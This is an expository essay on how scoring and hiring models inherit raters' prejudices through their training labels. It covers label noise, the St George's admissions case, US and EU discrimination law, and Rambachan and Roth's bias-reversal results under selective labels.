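Later reviews confirm that modelling a judge usually helps, though not by much. *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (Camerer, 1981) concluded that modelling a judge improves judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined 78 papers covering 259 task environments. The judges' average correlation with the truth was .55, compared with an estimated .64 for models of those judges. The gain was smaller for judges with more expertise.

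Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, excluded studies in which the judges received feedback or could learn during the task, since people rarely get such feedback in practice. The remaining 35 studies covered 52 tasks, from diagnosing heart disease to forecasting hail. Models of the judges did better than the judges themselves in 42 of the tasks, and the average gain in correlation was .07, with a 95% confidence interval from .01 to .13. The gain was .12 for models of novices and .03 for models of experts, but the interval for experts included zero.

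When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected for measurement error and similar problems, the average gain rose to .23. In this calculation, which used only the 44 tasks with enough information, experts gained slightly more than novices, the reverse of the uncorrected result. The direction of the overall effect is therefore better established than its size, and it remains unclear whether modelling helps experts or novices more.

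A model can become more accurate in this way and still keep all of a shared preference. Suppose true quality and the readers' random error both have a standard deviation of 2 points, and readers take 1 point off half the applicants for a reason unrelated to quality. A single reader's ratings would correlate .70 with true quality. If the features captured quality completely, a model trained on enough of these ratings would reach .97. An employer comparing these figures would see a large improvement, but half the applicants would still lose the full point.

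### One rater's quirk and a common preference

Whether a preference survives averaging depends on how many raters hold it. In the book *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein sort errors of judgment in a way that makes this clear. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, summarise the scheme for cancer doctors, who often disagree about where a tumour ends. Bias is the average error, and noise is the variability of the errors, so that

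mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Noise divides further into level noise and pattern noise. Level noise is a consistent difference between judges, for example when one doctor always draws larger outlines than another. Pattern noise arises when judges react differently to particular kinds of case, for example when one doctor is unusually cautious about a certain type of tumour. In this scheme, pattern noise includes occasion noise, which comes from passing circumstances such as fatigue or time pressure.

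Wahid and colleagues note that a psychological bias contributes to statistical bias if people broadly share it, and to noise if it differs from person to person. A model fitted by squared error keeps the average of the raters' preferences, weighted by how many of the relevant files each of them rated, as in the earlier example of three readers in ten who disliked a school. If ten readers rate the same number of files, a tenth of one reader's quirk remains in that average unless another reader has the opposite quirk.

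In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein compare bias to a shooting team whose shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye. An onlooker could predict where the next shot would land, and training rewards a model for making this kind of prediction.

For individual quirks, then, the number of raters matters more than the number of ratings. Suppose readers' reactions to a school average zero across the profession, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The average reaction of an institution's four readers will have a standard deviation of 0.5, whether they grade 400 files or 40,000. If one manager has written all of a firm's performance reviews, a model trained on them will learn that manager's quirks as thoroughly as it would learn a preference shared by a hundred managers.

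How an institution assigns files to readers also matters. A reader who is strict with everyone does little harm to the ranking if files are assigned at random. But if that reader handles all the applications from one region, the strictness lowers all its applicants' ratings, and a model that uses applicants' addresses can learn to rate people from that region lower.

A few studies have measured how much each source contributes to the disagreement. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) analysed a data set in which four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The same people reviewed the labels two months later. The researchers modelled the log-odds that a label departed from the consensus. On this scale, the standard deviation was 0.74 between items, 0.30 between labellers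 and 0.22 between rounds. The odds of a wrong label were about nine times higher for ambiguous items, although the researchers identified ambiguity partly from how people had labelled the items.

So the items mattered more than who labelled them. When everyone makes the same mistake about one item, asking more people about that item doesn't help. The mistake can still average out over many items, provided it isn't related to their features. But this calculation treated the consensus as correct, so it could not detect an error or preference that all four labellers shared.

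### Accidental errors that do not cancel

Some errors harm a group even though no rater prefers anyone. Suppose readers find foreign transcripts hard to interpret, and their errors have a standard deviation of 6 points for applicants from abroad and 2 points for the rest. As long as the errors average zero and the label is a number, 400 ratings per group give the right average to within about 0.3 points for applicants from abroad and 0.1 for the others. The larger errors also cancel, but reaching the same precision takes nine times as many ratings. Small groups have a similar disadvantage because they supply fewer ratings.

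The result changes if the school records only whether each applicant passed. Suppose the pass mark is 70 and the errors follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 2 for home applicants and 6 for foreign applicants. An applicant who deserves 72 passes 84% of the time if from home but only 63% of the time if from abroad. For an applicant who deserves 68, the figures are 16% and 37%. A model trained on these decisions, with features that reveal which applicants are from abroad, will score strong foreign applicants below equally strong home applicants, and weak foreign applicants above equally weak home applicants. When places are scarce and go to the highest scores, the comparison among strong applicants matters most, so foreign applicants are at a disadvantage.

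The same thing happens with any yes/no label. Let q be the share of some kind of applicant who are truly qualified. If a fraction a of the qualified ones wrongly receive a "no" and a fraction b of the unqualified ones wrongly receive a "yes", the average label is

q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b

Suppose 80% of the people in each of two groups are qualified, and labels are 1 for qualified and 0 for unqualified. If 10% of both qualified and unqualified people are mislabeled in one group, and 30% of both in the other, the average labels are 0.74 and 0.62. These errors don't offset each other, because there are four times as many qualified people to mark down as unqualified people to mark up. If only 20% of each group were qualified, the group with more errors would have the higher average, 0.38 against 0.26.

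Errors that run mostly in one direction do more damage. Suppose 80% of applicants from abroad and 80% of those at home are qualified, but an office records a rejection whenever a document fails to arrive. This happens to 30% of qualified applicants from abroad and 10% of those at home. With no errors the other way, the average label is 0.56 for applicants from abroad and 0.72 for those at home. More files would only make the model's estimates of these two figures more precise.

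Li and colleagues define label bias for such cases as a difference between groups in how often the label matches the truth. In the last example, labels match the truth less often for applicants from abroad, so the definition applies. But taken literally, the formula misses cases where the groups' errors differ in direction but not in frequency. If 10% of one group's labels are wrong, all in its favour, and 10% of another's are wrong, all to its disadvantage, the labels match the truth equally often for both groups. Comparing each group's average gap between label and true quality would reveal the difference.

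*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) studies label errors whose frequency depends on both the true class and the group. Wang, Liu and Levy showed that forcing a model to satisfy a fairness rule without allowing for such errors can make it less accurate and less fair, and they proposed changes to the training procedure that correct for these errors.

The error can also come from a device. A pulse oximeter, the clip that estimates blood oxygen from light passing through a finger, is less accurate on darker skin. Li and colleagues cite a finding that it missed dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. A model trained to predict oximeter readings would learn to miss the same patients, even though no one using the device preferred one patient to another.

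## How does this differ from deliberate discrimination?

No one meant to harm the patients whose low oxygen the oximeter missed, but Franglen knowingly put race into his program. When we call a biased score deliberate, we have to say whose intention we mean. The raters who supply the labels, the developer who trains a model on them, and the organisation that acts on the scores can each intend or know something different.

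### Who intended or knew what

Suppose a firm's managers took two points off women in performance reviews because they did not want women promoted. A developer who has never met the managers trains a model on the reviews. The managers discriminated deliberately, but the developer did not, and the firm's current directors may not know about it. A woman who applies next year still loses up to two points, depending on how strongly her file reveals her sex.

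Raters can also disadvantage a group without any conscious prejudice. In an example from Zuiderveen Borgesius, a company counts punctual employees as good ones. Poorer people often live further from work and arrive late because of traffic or delayed trains. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, the criterion lowers their ratings even when they do better work. Whether the managers are rating people below their true quality, and in that sense share a preference, depends on the job. Punctuality is part of being a good bus driver, but it may matter little for a programmer who could work at any hour.

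Some people at St George's knew about the penalties, and the school kept using the program. Collier quotes an internal memo that discussed the administrator's 1984 warning and urged silence "lest Dr Collier should hear of it", because he was known to care about racial questions. When Collier later asked the dean how the school chose its students, the dean told him he would not understand the program. But Younge reports that the school said it had no idea the program took account of race, and that nobody had raised the point when it reviewed the program. Both accounts may be true, since a manager can know something the governing committee does not. But if the memo is genuine, the school was partly responsible for its own ignorance after 1984.

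A developer's other choices can reveal what the developer knew. *Counterfactual fairness* describes a court case about a food delivery platform that ranked its riders. The ranking took no points off riders who missed work because of an accident on the job or a fault in the platform, but it made no exception for some other reasons for absence. The court concluded that the company had chosen not to excuse those absences, rather than being technically unable to. The case concerned absences, not copied ratings, but similar reasoning could apply to a developer who corrects the labels for one known bias and leaves another in place.

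Finally, a developer may choose biased labels to hide deliberate discrimination. If he wants the firm to hire fewer women, he can train the model on the hostile managers' reviews and ignore the sales figures, without writing a penalty for women into the software. He can then point out that the model was never given anyone's sex. If he uses the same reviews, features and training procedure as the unaware developer, he gets the same model, so evidence of intent would have to come from outside it, such as from emails or a record of the labels he considered and rejected.

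Proving intent is hard with human decisions too, because people may lie about their reasons or not know them. *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that software could make discrimination easier to prove, provided the law requires developers to keep the right records. A developer has to choose a label and a set of features explicitly, and an investigator can examine those choices.

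### Taste-based and statistical discrimination

Economists classify discrimination by the reason for it. In taste-based discrimination, which Gary Becker analysed in the 1950s, an employer dislikes dealing with a group and will give something up to avoid it. Becker expressed the dislike as a number, d. If a worker from that group has a wage of w, the employer acts as though the worker cost w(1 + d).

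Statistical discrimination, which Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow described in the early 1970s, requires no dislike. The employer can't observe quality directly, so he combines what he knows about the applicant with what he believes about the applicant's group. In a simple version of Phelps's model,

estimated quality = γ × form score + (1 − γ) × group average

where γ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the form is more reliable. Suppose γ is 0.5, and true quality averages 72 in group A and 68 in group B. For two applicants with form scores of 80, the best estimates are then 76 for the one from group A and 74 for the one from group B. Raters might depart from these estimates in several ways.

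| How the raters treat the group | Rating, group A | Rating, group B | Average error, A | Average error, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it and assume an average of 70 for everyone | 75 | 75 | −1 | +1 |
| Use the correct group averages | 76 | 74 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrongly believe that group B averages 60 | 76 | 70 | 0 | −4 |
| Use the correct averages, then take off 4 points out of dislike | 76 | 70 | 0 | −4 |

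A model trained on any of these sets of ratings, with the form score and the group among its features, would learn to reproduce them, whether they came from a taste, a mistaken belief or an accurate generalisation. Raters who dislike group B and raters who are merely wrong about it produce identical labels here, so the resulting models are also identical. The distinction matters more for changing the raters' behaviour, because better information might correct the mistaken belief but would do little about the dislike. Changing their behaviour would not alter the ratings already in the files.

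In this example, raters who use the correct averages produce no label bias, but they give the applicant from group B two points less for an equally good form. Raters who ignore the group rate the two forms the same, but their ratings are a point too low for group A and a point too high for group B. Removing label bias is therefore a different aim from treating people alike, and the law often requires equal treatment even where a generalisation is accurate. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled in *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* that an employer could not make women pay more than men into a pension fund, although women live longer on average.

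Lowry and Macpherson suggested that medical employers might avoid women because they expected women, on average, to take more time off for their families. Lowry and Macpherson accepted the concern as valid, but recommended crèches instead of refusing to appoint women. No one measured how much of the selectors' behaviour at St George's came from such beliefs and how much from dislike.

Hinsch argues in *Fairness and Non-Discrimination* that discriminatory patterns in computer scoring come from statistical discrimination, because machines lack the attitudes of racists and sexists. This account fits a model trained on accurate outcomes that group membership helps predict. It is incomplete for a model trained on the ratings in the table's bottom row, because that model uses group membership statistically, but part of what it predicts is the raters' dislike.

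### How discrimination can arise without intent

The best-known legal account of the problem is an essay by two American scholars, first posted in 2014 and published in the *California Law Review* in 2016. Barocas and Selbst (2014), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, argue that discrimination by such systems is almost always "an unintentional emergent property of the algorithm's use". In Zuiderveen Borgesius's summary, they identify five ways it can arise:

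- The developer chooses a target, such as punctuality, that puts a group at a disadvantage.
- People label the training examples in a biased way.
- The data come from a biased sample.
- The developer chooses features that describe some groups less well than others.
- Features that look neutral act as proxies for group membership.

A system inherits a preference when the labels it is trained on are biased. The raters' opinions become the labels only if the system is trained to predict their ratings, and the features, including any proxies, determine how much of the preference reaches the scores. Biased sampling can cause harm even when every record is correct, as when the police record more crime among the people they stop most often.

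Barocas and Selbst use St George's as an example of biased labelling, but it is an awkward example of unintended discrimination because Franglen knew that the formula included sex and race. A developer who trains a model on text embeddings is a better example.

In the clearest cases of deliberate discrimination, the same person forms an intention, makes a decision and harms someone. When a model inherits a preference, a manager forms the intention in one year, a developer builds the model in another, and the model lowers the score of an applicant neither of them has met. In the review *Discrimination by Database*, Grimmelmann (2014) writes that "individual acts of invidious discrimination dissolve into the dataset".

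### When copying a rule is itself discrimination

UK and EU law distinguish between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, without an adequate justification. Legal Cheek's *Could you be fired by a robot* gives the example of a workplace ban on headgear, which applies to everyone but disadvantages Muslim, Jewish and Sikh employees. *Algorithmic discrimination at work* (Kelly-Lyth, 2023) explains that employers can defend indirect discrimination by justifying the rule, but in most employment cases the law prohibits direct discrimination outright. The main exception is a genuine occupational requirement, which is hard to prove.

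In February 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality concluded that St George's had directly discriminated on racial grounds, contrary to the Race Relations Act 1976. Franglen had written the program to save work and make the grading more consistent, but these aims did not help the school. The finding depended on whether the school had treated applicants less favourably on racial grounds, and its program had done so by penalising non-European names.

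The Commission also did not excuse the staff who were unaware of the penalties. According to Lowry and Macpherson, it held that everyone who takes part in a selection process that uses a computer program is responsible for finding out what the program contains. It also criticised those who knew about the bias and failed to report it. But it decided not to serve the school with a non-discrimination notice, a formal order it had the power to issue.

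The finding is limited as a precedent because it came from a public body's investigation, not a court, and the school accepted it. Race was also an explicit input to the program, so the Commission did not have to decide whether a model that infers race from other features discriminates directly.

British courts have dealt with a related problem in human decisions. *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990) concerned a council that let people of state pension age swim free. Women then reached that age at 60 and men at 65, so Peter James had to pay and his wife did not, though both were 61. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, even though the council only wanted to help pensioners. The law firm Mishcon de Reya explains in a discussion of AI systems that an inherently discriminatory criterion can lead to direct discrimination even if the decision maker never thinks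 about the protected characteristic.

The UK Supreme Court considered the question again in 2009, in a case about the admissions policy of JFS, a Jewish school in London. Kelly-Lyth points to the court's distinction between grounds that are inherently racial and decisions a person makes on subjectively racial grounds. The subjective kind includes bias the decision maker is unaware of. On Kelly-Lyth's reading, employees who lose out because of their managers' implicit bias can therefore claim direct discrimination, although EU courts have not recognised this as explicitly.

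In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022), Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth extend this reasoning to software. They challenge the broad consensus that the law should treat algorithmic bias mainly as indirect discrimination. They argue that this narrow focus is legally flawed and undesirable, and that some common forms of algorithmic bias may be direct discrimination. On this view, an organisation that copies a discriminatory rule can discriminate directly without wanting to or noticing the rule.

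This argument is strongest when the model receives the protected characteristic itself, or a feature that corresponds to it as exactly as pension age once corresponded to sex. It is less certain when the model combines many features that are each weakly related to the characteristic. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) proposes two tests for such cases. The first, proxy capacity, is whether the system's inputs or internal calculations can stand in for the protected characteristic. The second, proxy use, is whether the system relies on that stand-in in its decisions.

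The admissions experiment by Isley and colleagues shows how the tests might work. The embeddings revealed applicants' sex almost perfectly, which is strong evidence of capacity. When the raters' labels favoured men, changing the signs of sex in a file also changed its score, which is evidence of use. But even this stand-in for sex is inexact, because a woman whose file looks like most men's files can gain points from it, whereas pension age separated women from men without exception. *James* and the JFS case did not establish how close to exact a statistical stand-in has to be.

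Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, offer a rival account that gives the decision maker's reasoning a larger role. They argue that a person discriminates directly by treating someone adversely and counting that person's protected characteristic as a reason to do so. The hostile managers meet this test. An employer who unknowingly relies on a model trained on their ratings doesn't seem to, because nobody counts an applicant's sex as a reason when the decision is made. The case would then have to be indirect discrimination. Weerts and colleagues identify a similar gap in existing law, which has no clear test of subjective discrimination for a machine.

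In US law, the nearest equivalent to direct discrimination is disparate treatment, or treating people differently because of a protected trait. A rule that openly refers to the trait can be disparate treatment even without ill will, as the pension case shows, so a program like Franglen's probably would be too. When the rule looks neutral, the plaintiff generally has to prove intent to discriminate. That is difficult if only the raters had that intent and they took no part in the decision about the plaintiff.

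### Can an organisation justify a score that predicts past ratings?

Disparate impact, the US counterpart of indirect discrimination, does not require intent. University of Miami Law Review's *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* describes how such a case proceeds under employment law. The plaintiff identifies a neutral practice that has a statistically significant effect on a protected group. The employer can respond by showing that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that the employer refused to adopt and that serves the employer's needs without such an effect.

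A plaintiff can often meet their part of this test easily when a model has inherited a preference. If a model trained on a panel's decisions selects 30% of men and 20% of women, it selects women at two thirds the rate of men. Guidelines that US agencies adopted in 1978 treated a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact.

Label bias can strengthen an employer's legal defense. Barocas and Selbst point out that an employer can defend a practice by showing that it predicts future employment outcomes, and finding such predictions is the purpose of data mining. They conclude that Title VII, the section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans discrimination at work, "would appear to bless its use" even where the correlations reflect past prejudice. If the outcome is the managers' next review, a model that copies their preference will predict it better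 than a fair model would, so the preference becomes evidence that the model is related to the job.

Kelly-Lyth works through the same problem in EU law. In her example, an employer trains a model on past successful applications, and it favours people who speak slowly, use active verbs and play certain sports. Those who score well later get good assessments from managers and quick promotions. The employer has to show that the system pursues a legitimate aim, is suitable for achieving it, and is the least discriminatory option that acceptably balances the interests of employer and employee. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker thinks that accurate systems will often pass this test, because no human process will be as effective. Kelly-Lyth replies that the managers may favour men, in which case the model is accurate only at predicting the results of unequal treatment. She proposes that courts ask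 why each feature is relevant to the job, or refuse to accept predicting "culture fit" as a legitimate aim. Michael Selmi, an American legal scholar she cites, doubts that a US court would accept unexplained correlations, especially from a model built on biased data.

The search for a less discriminatory alternative has the same weakness. Kelly-Lyth argues that an employer who can reasonably obtain an equally accurate and less biased system should use it. But if a court measures accuracy against biased ratings, the fairer system will look worse, as it did in the experiment by Peña, Serna and colleagues. A court can avoid this mistake only if it has evidence of true quality that does not come from the same raters.

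Saving staff time, Franglen's original purpose, would probably not justify indirect discrimination on its own. Kelly-Lyth cites EU rulings suggesting that employers can't justify such discrimination merely because it saves them money.

### The law in late 2026

The most closely watched US case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, an African American man over 40, says that screening software from Workday, a supplier of personnel systems, unlawfully rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed much of his case to continue. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains that the court held Workday could plausibly be its customers' agent if they had delegated part of their hiring authority to its software. The ruling means that a software supplier, as well as the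 employer using its product, may be liable for screening applicants the supplier would never employ.

After two rounds of motions to dismiss, Mobley went forward with claims of disparate impact by race, age and disability, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary approval for a nationwide collective action on the age claim. She found that the applicants' claims shared a central question, whether Workday's recommendation system had a disparate impact on applicants over 40. The plaintiffs do not need to prove intentional discrimination to win a disparate impact claim, according to Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday’s AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*.

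Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law protects only employees, not job applicants, from disparate impact. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts had taken this view, while the California district court had rejected it in 2017. The judge allowed the claims, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June she had also refused to dismiss claims under California law. These rulings concerned whether the case could proceed, and Duane Morris stresses that the June decision was not a final ruling on the merits. The plaintiffs still had to prove that the software disadvantaged them, and proving that would not establish whether the disadvantage came from past ratings.

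Federal policy has meanwhile moved in the other direction. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. In September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, told its staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department repealed its own rules against disparate impact in programmes it funds. But Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and a president can't repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs can still sue, though with less help from the government. Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* describes the conflict between the change in federal policy and cases such as Mobley's.

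The EU's AI Act regulates training data without requiring anyone to prove first that a system harmed them. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems, including those for hiring and university admissions, to examine their training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. Developers must also state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. This requirement is relevant to label bias, because a developer using performance reviews would have to state that they are supposed to measure performance, and an inspector could question that assumption.

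These duties do not yet apply. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, reports both dates. Until then, applicants in the EU must rely mainly on the existing rules against direct and indirect discrimination, along with data protection law. Kelly-Lyth noted that the original proposal for the Act would not have changed the framework of discrimination law.

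### Should liability depend on intent?

People who want liability to depend on intent usually begin by arguing that a developer who inherits a firm's records is not to blame for the managers' prejudice, because the developer did not create it and may have no practical way to find it, especially if the firm doesn't record its applicants' race. Executive Order 14281 also argues that the threat of disparate impact claims pushes employers to consider race and balance their workforces by group, which is itself a form of unequal treatment. Barocas and Selbst favour stronger remedies than the order does, but acknowledge that altering a model's results to help a group would be legally and politically contested.

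Holding employers liable for discrimination they didn't intend could also discourage some of them from adopting less biased tools. Kelly-Lyth imagines two employers who both notice that their managers' assessments produce unequal results. One replaces the assessments with a scoring tool, and the other keeps the managers because it has read about algorithmic bias. The tool could be less biased than the managers and still be easier to challenge, because it leaves a clear statistical record.

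However, the applicant loses the same points whether the bias came from malice, a mistaken belief or old files that nobody checked. A rule based on intent also rewards employers for not testing their models, because a firm that never tests can truthfully say it didn't know its model penalized women. A developer who chose biased labels to hide discrimination will say the same thing, and their model will be identical to an innocent developer's.

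*Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of discrimination that leaves out intent. It would flag decisions that favour one group over similarly qualified members of another, whether or not the decision maker considered group membership. This measure suits preferences that a system inherits from its raters, provided the data on qualification does not come from the same biased raters. If it does, a woman whose managers underrated her will look less qualified, and the gap in decisions will seem justified.

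Intent seems more relevant to how severely a court should penalise the people responsible than to whether a practice should stop, since a biased score does the same harm whatever its origin. The law already makes some use of this distinction. Under Title VII, a plaintiff can win compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination, but not for disparate impact alone. British employment tribunals must consider other remedies before awarding compensation for unintentional indirect discrimination.

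People can also learn what a system does after they start using it. Before 1984, some of the managers at St George's may not have known what the program did. After the administrator's warning, at least one of them knew, and each later use of the program became harder to describe as an accident.

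## Does the result depend on which label the model is trained on?

Franglen fitted his program to the selection panel's grades. If he had instead used admitted students' exam results, which a medical school also has, the panel's prejudice might have helped the applicants it marked down. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, show that when a model predicts how selected people later performed, more bias against a group in the selection can make the model more favourable to that group. This effect, which they call bias reversal, is the main challenge to the common view that a model trained on data from biased people must inherit their bias.

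A college learns how well applicants do in its courses only if it admits them, a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a firm never sees the work of the applicants it turned away. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. Biased selectors can distort the training data even if every label is correct, because they decide which people have labels.

### A biased manager who knows more than the database

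In the hiring version of Rambachan and Roth's model, a manager estimates how productive each applicant would be. Some of what the manager knows, such as the applicant's education and experience, goes into the database as features, X. The manager also notices things that nobody records, such as how well the applicant explained a past project. Call this unrecorded information U. The manager hires an applicant when

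E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c + τR

Here Y is the applicant's true productivity, c is the usual standard, and R is 1 for members of the disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else. The manager therefore requires τ more productivity from the disadvantaged group, which is taste-based discrimination in Becker's sense.

A developer later trains a model to predict productivity, using only the people the manager hired. With squared error, an applicant's score approaches the average productivity of past hires with the same features and group. Those hires must have looked good on U, or the manager would have rejected them, so their average is higher than the average for all applicants with the same record. If τ goes up, members of the disadvantaged group need an even better U to be hired. Those who are hired are then more productive on average, so the model gives the whole group a higher score.

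### Three labels for the same decisions

Suppose applicants with identical records vary in a quality that the manager can see but nobody records. For both men and women, it ranges from 1 to 5, with each value equally likely, so it averages 3. The manager hires men at 3 or above, but women only at 4 or above.

The hired men have qualities of 3, 4 and 5, so a model trained on the outcomes of those hired predicts 4.0 for men. The hired women have qualities of 4 and 5, so it predicts 4.5 for women. If the firm ranks new applicants by score, every woman with this record will come ahead of every man with the same record.

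The developer could instead train the model on the hiring decisions, using all applicants. The manager hired three of every five men and two of every five women, so the model gives 0.6 for men and 0.4 for women. A third option is to keep the outcome as the label but enter zero for everyone the manager did not hire. The average label is then (0 + 0 + 3 + 4 + 5)/5, or 2.4, for men and (0 + 0 + 0 + 4 + 5)/5, or 1.8, for women. Both of these models rank women below men, as the manager did.

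The next table varies the standard for women and keeps the standard for men at 3, so the men's scores stay at 4.0, 0.6 and 2.4.

| The manager hires women at | Women's score: outcome among those hired | Women's score: hiring decision | Women's score: outcome, with zero for the unhired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or above | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 or above | 3.5 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 3 or above, as for men | 4.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
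| 4 or above | 4.5 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| 5 only | 5.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Each time the manager raises the standard, the weakest of the women who were being hired are no longer hired. A model trained on outcomes among those hired then has no data on them, so its average score for women goes up. The training data for the other two models still includes them, now with a label of zero, so those models' average scores for women go down. Rambachan and Roth prove that, whatever the distribution of quality, the scores either move in these directions or stay the same.

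In the top two rows, the reversal works against women. If the manager favours women and hires them at 2 or above, the model of outcomes scores them at 3.5, below the men. In the same way, a university that deliberately admits more applicants from one group could end up with a model that gives that group lower scores.

Bias reversal makes a model more favourable to a group, but not more accurate. In the example, the true average is 3 for both sexes, so the model overestimates men by 1.0 and women by 1.5, and the overestimate for women grows with the manager's bias. Rambachan and Roth take no position on whether the resulting model is fair. They compare models trained on the decisions of more and less biased selectors, and a group might still score lower than another for reasons unrelated to the selection.

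The example also doesn't hold if the manager hires every woman who applies, because the model of outcomes then gets their average exactly right, or if the manager hires none, because the model then has no outcomes for women to learn from. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) analyses this whole range for a firm deciding which disadvantaged applicants to hire. It compares a model trained on whether accepted applicants were qualified with one trained on the acceptance decisions.

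The folk wisdom is right for two kinds of label that developers use in practice. Rambachan and Roth cite several papers reporting that developers of hiring software commonly train it on past human decisions, and they note that entering zero for missing outcomes is common in some medical applications.

### A simulation with police searches

Rambachan and Roth present their main model in terms of police searches, where bias adds people to the data instead of removing them. Officers who are biased against African Americans search them on weaker suspicion, so the additional people searched are less likely to be carrying anything illegal. A model trained on what the searches found will therefore learn a lower average risk for African Americans, which favours them because a lower score means fewer searches.

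Rambachan and Roth tested this on records from New York's Stop, Question and Frisk programme, under which the police stopped pedestrians more than 4 million times between 2008 and 2013 and searched more than 350,000 of them. The records give each person's race, age, sex and build, the time and place of the stop, and whether a search found contraband. They also give the officer's stated reason for the stop, such as a suspicious object. In the test, this reason stands in for U, the information available to officers but not to a model.

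They kept only the stops of white and African American people that led to a search, because only those had a known outcome, and split them in half. They fitted a logistic regression to the first half to predict contraband from everything in the records, including the officer's reason. They used this model to decide which people in the second half a simulated officer would have searched, and discarded the search results for the rest. They controlled how biased the simulated officer was by setting a lower search threshold for African Americans than for white people. The officer always searched half the people, while African Americans' share of the searches varied from 80% to 95%.

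For each level of simulated bias, they trained three models without the officer's reason and counted how many African Americans each one placed in the riskier half. As the bias grew, the model that predicted contraband among searched people placed fewer African Americans in that half. The model that predicted the search decision placed more there, as did the model that counted unsearched people as carrying no contraband.

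The simulation shows that the theory holds with real records and a standard fitting method. It can't show that a model trained on New York's actual searches would reverse the real officers' bias, because the simulated officer followed exactly the rule the theory assumes and the data contained only people whom real officers had already chosen to search.

### What the reversal depends on

The manager has to know something useful that the database lacks. If all the manager's information were in the database, the manager would hire either all the women with a given record or none of them. For records where the manager hired all the women, the average outcome would be a correct estimate, and the model would neither inherit the bias nor reverse it. For records where the manager hired none, the model would have to extrapolate from women with better records.

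Rambachan and Roth show that the reversal still occurs even if the manager's estimates contain random errors, as long as those errors are unrelated to U and to the outcome and their distribution meets a technical condition. The normal distribution meets this condition.

The model also has to be able to tell the groups apart. If sex is not among the features but the other features reveal it completely, the result is the same. If they reveal it only partly, the gap between the groups can move in the opposite direction. Suppose 90 men and 10 women apply with engineering degrees, and nearly all the other women have a different degree. The manager raises the standard for women from 3 to 4, but no woman with the other degree is close enough to the standard to be affected. The average outcome among hired engineers rises from 4.00 to about 4.03, because two of the weaker women are no longer hired.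 A model that is given the degree but not the sex raises all engineers' scores by that small amount, and nine tenths of the engineers are men. The added bias against women therefore raises men's average score more than women's.

The same proxy features therefore let a model of past decisions copy the selectors' preference and allow the reversal when a model predicts outcomes among those selected.

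The kind of discrimination also matters. Rambachan and Roth assume a manager who judges everyone equally well but sets a higher standard for some, and they warn that other kinds may give different results. Suppose the readers at a university can't interpret foreign transcripts, so they admit 40% of foreign applicants more or less at random. The unrecorded quality of those students averages 3.0. The readers admit home applicants whose unrecorded quality is 3 or above, and these students average 4.0. A model trained on exam results will then predict scores a full point lower for foreign applicants, even though the two groups of applicants are equally good and every exam result is correct.

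The most important assumption is that the outcome is measured without bias. In the police example, this means officers don't plant evidence on African Americans or ignore what they find on white people. Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that biased measurement is often a serious concern in practice.

### Outcomes that are ratings in disguise

Many employers measure how a hire turned out with a supervisor's performance review, which is another rating. Suppose that in the example above, where women have to reach 4 and men only 3, supervisors take one point off every woman's review. The hired women really average 4.5, but their reviews average 3.5, against 4.0 for the men, so a model trained on the reviews will rank women below men. The stricter hiring standard had raised women's average by half a point, so a half-point penalty in the reviews cancels the reversal, and a larger one makes the model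 rank women lower. The two biases will often occur together, since the person who hires an employee may also review their work.

Sales figures and other counts depend on how people treated the employee, so they are less objective than they look. A manager who gives the best accounts to men will lower women's sales, even if the records are accurate.

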